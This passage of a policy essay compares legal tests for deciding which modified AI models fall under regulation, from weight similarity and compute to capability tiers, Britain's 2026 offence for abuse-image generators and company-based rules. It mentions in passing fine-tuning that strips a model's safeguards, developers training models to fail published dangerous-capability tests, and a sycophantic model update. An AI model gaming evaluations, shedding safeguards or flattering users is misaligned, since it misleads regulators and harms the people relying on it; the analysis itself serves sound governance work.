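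If a company keeps a suspect model's weights on its own servers, an inspector can examine only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether those answers match the supposed parent's more often than the answers of unrelated control models do. Merging can also weaken this kind of evidence. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), an older method did no better than chance after researchers blended two Qwen models, while the paper's new method still made no errors.

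Without an agreed test, it is hard to settle whether one model was derived from another, as a dispute in July 2025 showed. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weight patterns of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7 on that measure. Huawei denied copying, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis. In the American trials over XLR-11, qualified experts also lacked an accepted method.

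A rule based on descent would give most modifiers fair notice, since people who fine-tune a model generally know which one they started from. Someone who downloads a renamed copy may not know its origin, and would need protection like the knowledge requirement in *McFadden*.

The main objection is that descent is a very poor predictor of harm. All five versions, including the compressed copy, descend from the base model. A rule based on descent therefore makes most sense when the problem lies in the base model, such as when its developer discovers a hidden fault after release and the authority wants to warn everyone running a descendant.

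Measuring weight similarity doesn't solve this. One fine-tune of Llama 2 that Bin Adil and Aamir tested scored 0.9998 for similarity to its parent, where 1 is a perfect match, while a four-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998. By this measure, the compressed copy had changed more than the fine-tune.

### Compute

The best argument for using compute is that it gives governments advance warning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling up a model's initial training takes large amounts of chips and energy, which regulators can track, and that they can roughly predict how capable the model will be. Developers also get fair notice of whether the rule will apply, because they can calculate a model's compute before they start training.

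The prediction works for training a model from scratch but not for modifying one. The medical fine-tune used 50 times as much compute as the uncensored version, so any threshold low enough to cover the uncensored version would also cover the medical one. The merge used almost no compute. The biology version would cost about $5,400 to train at $2 per chip-hour, and the Commission's threshold for this base model is about 3,500 times the compute that version would use. The AI Office's abandoned draft threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have covered both the biology version and a version trained on 2 billion tokens of Finnish poetry.

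Compute is also hard to verify afterwards. Whoever modified the model has the invoices, but an inspector who has only the finished file can't tell how much compute was used. Toh and Jain use compute only to move models into a stricter category, so a model can still be placed there even if it used little compute.

### Training data

Training data predicts the effect of a fine-tune better than compute does, as Wang and colleagues found when they scored individual examples for risk. A rule could cover any model trained on more than, say, 10 million tokens of virology. It would apply to the biology version but not the uncensored one, whose training data might contain no virology. If legislators widened the rule to include medical text, it would also apply to the medical fine-tune.

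Modifiers can check a rule based on training data before they train, and a well-written definition would give them fair notice. But outsiders usually can't verify what went into a model, and an uploader could avoid the rule by misdescribing the data. Even an honest description can mislead, because the examples that did the most damage to safeguards in Wang's experiments came from ordinary collections of instructions.

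Training data works best for drawing the line when possessing it is already a crime or few people can get it. Police who find child abuse images alongside a model trained on them don't need to explain how the data affects the model's behaviour. Specialised biological data might also be scarce enough to control, but published virology papers are not.

### Measured capability

A regulator can test whether a model can help design a pathogen. Capability is therefore the best predictor of this kind of harm, and the only marker here that lets the regulator tell the biology version from the Finnish one without asking what training data the maker used.

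But nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists. The DEA made a similar objection to defining the fentanyl class partly by effect. The problem is smaller for models if the maker tests before publishing, but an individual working at home may lack the skills and money to test.

Scores near the limit also depend partly on luck. Suppose a rule covers any model that scores 60% or more on a 200-question test. A model whose true ability is 58% would have about a 30% chance of reaching 60%. Keeping the questions secret would deny developers fair notice, because they couldn't check in advance whether they comply, but developers could train a model to fail published questions. The regulator could publish the skills tested and the score limit, and keep only the questions secret.

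Some governments may publish even less. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group that wants binding rules for AI, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Developers can't comply in advance with limits they haven't been told about.

A rule based on capability would also miss the removal of safeguards. The uncensored version can do only what the base model could do if it didn't refuse. If a regulator tested every model with its safeguards removed, the two would get the same score, and the regulator would need a separate test of refusals to tell them apart.

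### Purpose and the British offence

Britain has already passed a rule that defines a class of AI models by their purpose. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for "facilitating" their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator". A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the rule covers small adapters as well as complete models. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

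Before the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were illegal, but the models that offenders fine-tuned to make them were not. The government's factsheet on the Act describes offenders training ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, found an anonymous page linking to models for generating images of 128 named victims.

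The offence covers every model made for this purpose, including future models, without a list or a compute threshold. It has defences for people who receive a generator unasked and don't keep it for an unreasonable time, and for people who didn't know and had no reason to suspect what they had. The accused must prove these defences, whereas in American drug analogue cases the prosecution must prove that the seller had the necessary knowledge. A hosting company is not liable for storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to hold such models for testing, which avoids some of the trouble that Schedule I caused for researchers.

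The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but this offence didn't take effect that day. Ministers brought a first group of provisions into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police. In late August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed the offence as not yet in force anywhere in the United Kingdom. Ministers have since made further regulations to start other parts of the Act, so this may have changed.

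The same Act contains a similar rule for "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people. A memorandum by the Home Office and Ministry of Justice describes offences of making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply these tools, but does not mention possession. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on these offences, published on 15 October.

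A rule based on purpose works well for abuse images because a model adapted to make them has no legitimate use outside policing and testing. Its maker knows what it is for, and the training data, file name and sales pitch can be evidence of that. The factsheet says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at people who optimise models specifically for abuse. But "facilitating" is a broad word, and courts may have to decide whether it covers someone who removes every limit from a general image model knowing that some users want to make abuse images with it.

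A similar offence for biological weapons would miss much more, because the maker of the biology version may be a vaccine laboratory with no bad intentions, and the model would be just as useful to a terrorist who downloaded it. Purpose is also easy to disguise when a model has legitimate uses. Spice makers printed "not for human consumption" on their packets, and the maker of the uncensored version could write "for safety research" on its model card.

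Toh and Jain sensibly propose letting a model's declared purpose make the rules stricter but never looser. If a developer says a model is for schools but it has dangerous skills, the law would treat it according to those skills.

### Sorting models into tiers

Toh and Jain's September 2026 paper proposes a scheme that uses several markers together to decide who may have a model. Tier 1 is for learning, and its models are deliberately limited and may be downloaded anonymously by anyone. Tier 2 is for research and business, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability, though its weaker models could be open-weight. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems, which only approved organisations could use and nobody could download.

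An independent body would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four scales and place it in the highest tier that any of them indicates:

- **Capability:** mainly tests of dangerous skills, with training compute as a rough first check.
- **Autonomy:** how far the system acts without a person, from answering single prompts to acquiring resources or changing how it runs.
- **Domain:** how serious a failure could be where people use it, such as in aviation or biological design.
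- **Use and safety:** what the developer offers it for, and how well its safeguards have held up.

The case for using a model's highest rating is that being harmless in other ways doesn't offset one serious danger. If the base model is in Tier 2, the biology version would move to Tier 3 on two scales. The uncensored version has lost its safeguards, so it would either get the narrowest access Tier 2 allows or move up provisionally.

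Taking the highest rating also makes false alarms more likely. If each scale rated a model too high 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 19% of models would end up in too high a tier. Toh and Jain don't give numerical boundaries between the tiers, so nobody can yet estimate the real error rate.

Another difficulty is their safety test for open-weight models, which checks whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. No published method yet reliably prevents their removal. Applied strictly, the test would put most capable open-weight models under the tightest conditions in Tier 2 or move them into Tier 3.

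That result may sometimes be right. In the example, the weights of the Tier 2 base model are already public when someone spends $5,400 to turn it into a Tier 3 model. Moving the biology version to Tier 3 can't undo the base model's release. A tier system for open weights therefore has to rate a base model by the worst version that others could cheaply make from it. This requires the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

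Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless. They claim only that their approach would make the spread of dangerous models rarer and more expensive. They also acknowledge that restricting access would concentrate the most capable AI in fewer hands. That is a serious disadvantage for people outside large organisations, even if vetted researchers can still apply for access.

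### The five versions under five rules

The next table applies each rule as if someone checked every version honestly. Under the similarity rule, a version shares the base model's approval if the similarity between their weights is at least 0.999. The descent rule covers every descendant of the base model, and the compute rule uses the Commission's one-third threshold. The capability tier covers any version with more dangerous skills than the base model.

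The last row adapts the change-control plans that device makers use. The base model's developer would get approval for a plan that lets anyone publish compressed copies and professional fine-tunes without a new review, as long as these versions pass tests of refusals and dangerous skills. Any other change would need a review.

| Rule | Compressed copy | Medical fine-tune | Uncensored version | Merge | Biology version |
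|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of weights | Wrongly caught | Rightly ignored | Missed | Missed | Probably caught |
| Descent | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Compute threshold | Rightly ignored | Rightly ignored | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Capability tier | Rightly ignored | Rightly ignored | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Change-control plan | Rightly ignored | Wrongly caught if it narrowly fails the refusal test | Caught | Caught | Caught |

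The plan does best because it is the only rule here that tests both safeguards and skills. It also depends most on developers' cooperation. The company behind the medical fine-tune might run the tests, but the volunteer who made the uncensored version would not. A similarity rule could compare benchmark scores instead of weights, as the EU's Code of Practice does, but it would make roughly the same mistakes as the capability tier.

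Legislators could reduce these errors by combining markers, as Congress did when it defined synthetic cannabinoids by both structure and effect. A rule for AI models could cover descendants of a named base model that also fail a short test of refusals or dangerous skills. A hosting site could automatically find the files descended from that base model and test only those. The rule would spare the compressed copy and probably the medical fine-tune, but the maker of the biology version could still avoid it by distilling that version into a model with no traceable parent.

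Williams and colleagues sketch another combination, in which a modifier's duties depend on the base model, the change and what the modifier knows.

### Regulating the company

All these rules have to distinguish one version from another. Regulating companies would avoid much of that work. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a debate over whether to regulate AI models or their uses, and argue that laws on frontier AI should instead cover large developers.

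Supervising the company rather than each model works best for updates. An authority that supervised OpenAI would not have needed to decide whether the sycophantic GPT-4o update was a new model. It could have asked why the release process had no test for sycophancy and why the company released the update despite expert testers' doubts. A company also knows whether it is covered, and it can't avoid the rules by renaming a model or splitting one large change into several small ones.

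In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI objects that no existing American law requires large developers' safety frameworks to deal adequately with the risks. ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. This is a good argument against letting companies set their own standards, but legislators could regulate companies and still write the standards themselves, as they do for banks.

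Derivatives are a harder problem for company-based rules. In the example, the law would apply to the developer of the base model, and could require it to test what others might do with the weights before publishing them. It would not apply to the volunteer, or to a small laboratory with $5,400 to spend on the biology version. If the base model came from a foreign company outside the law's reach, the law might impose no duties on anyone responsible for the six models.
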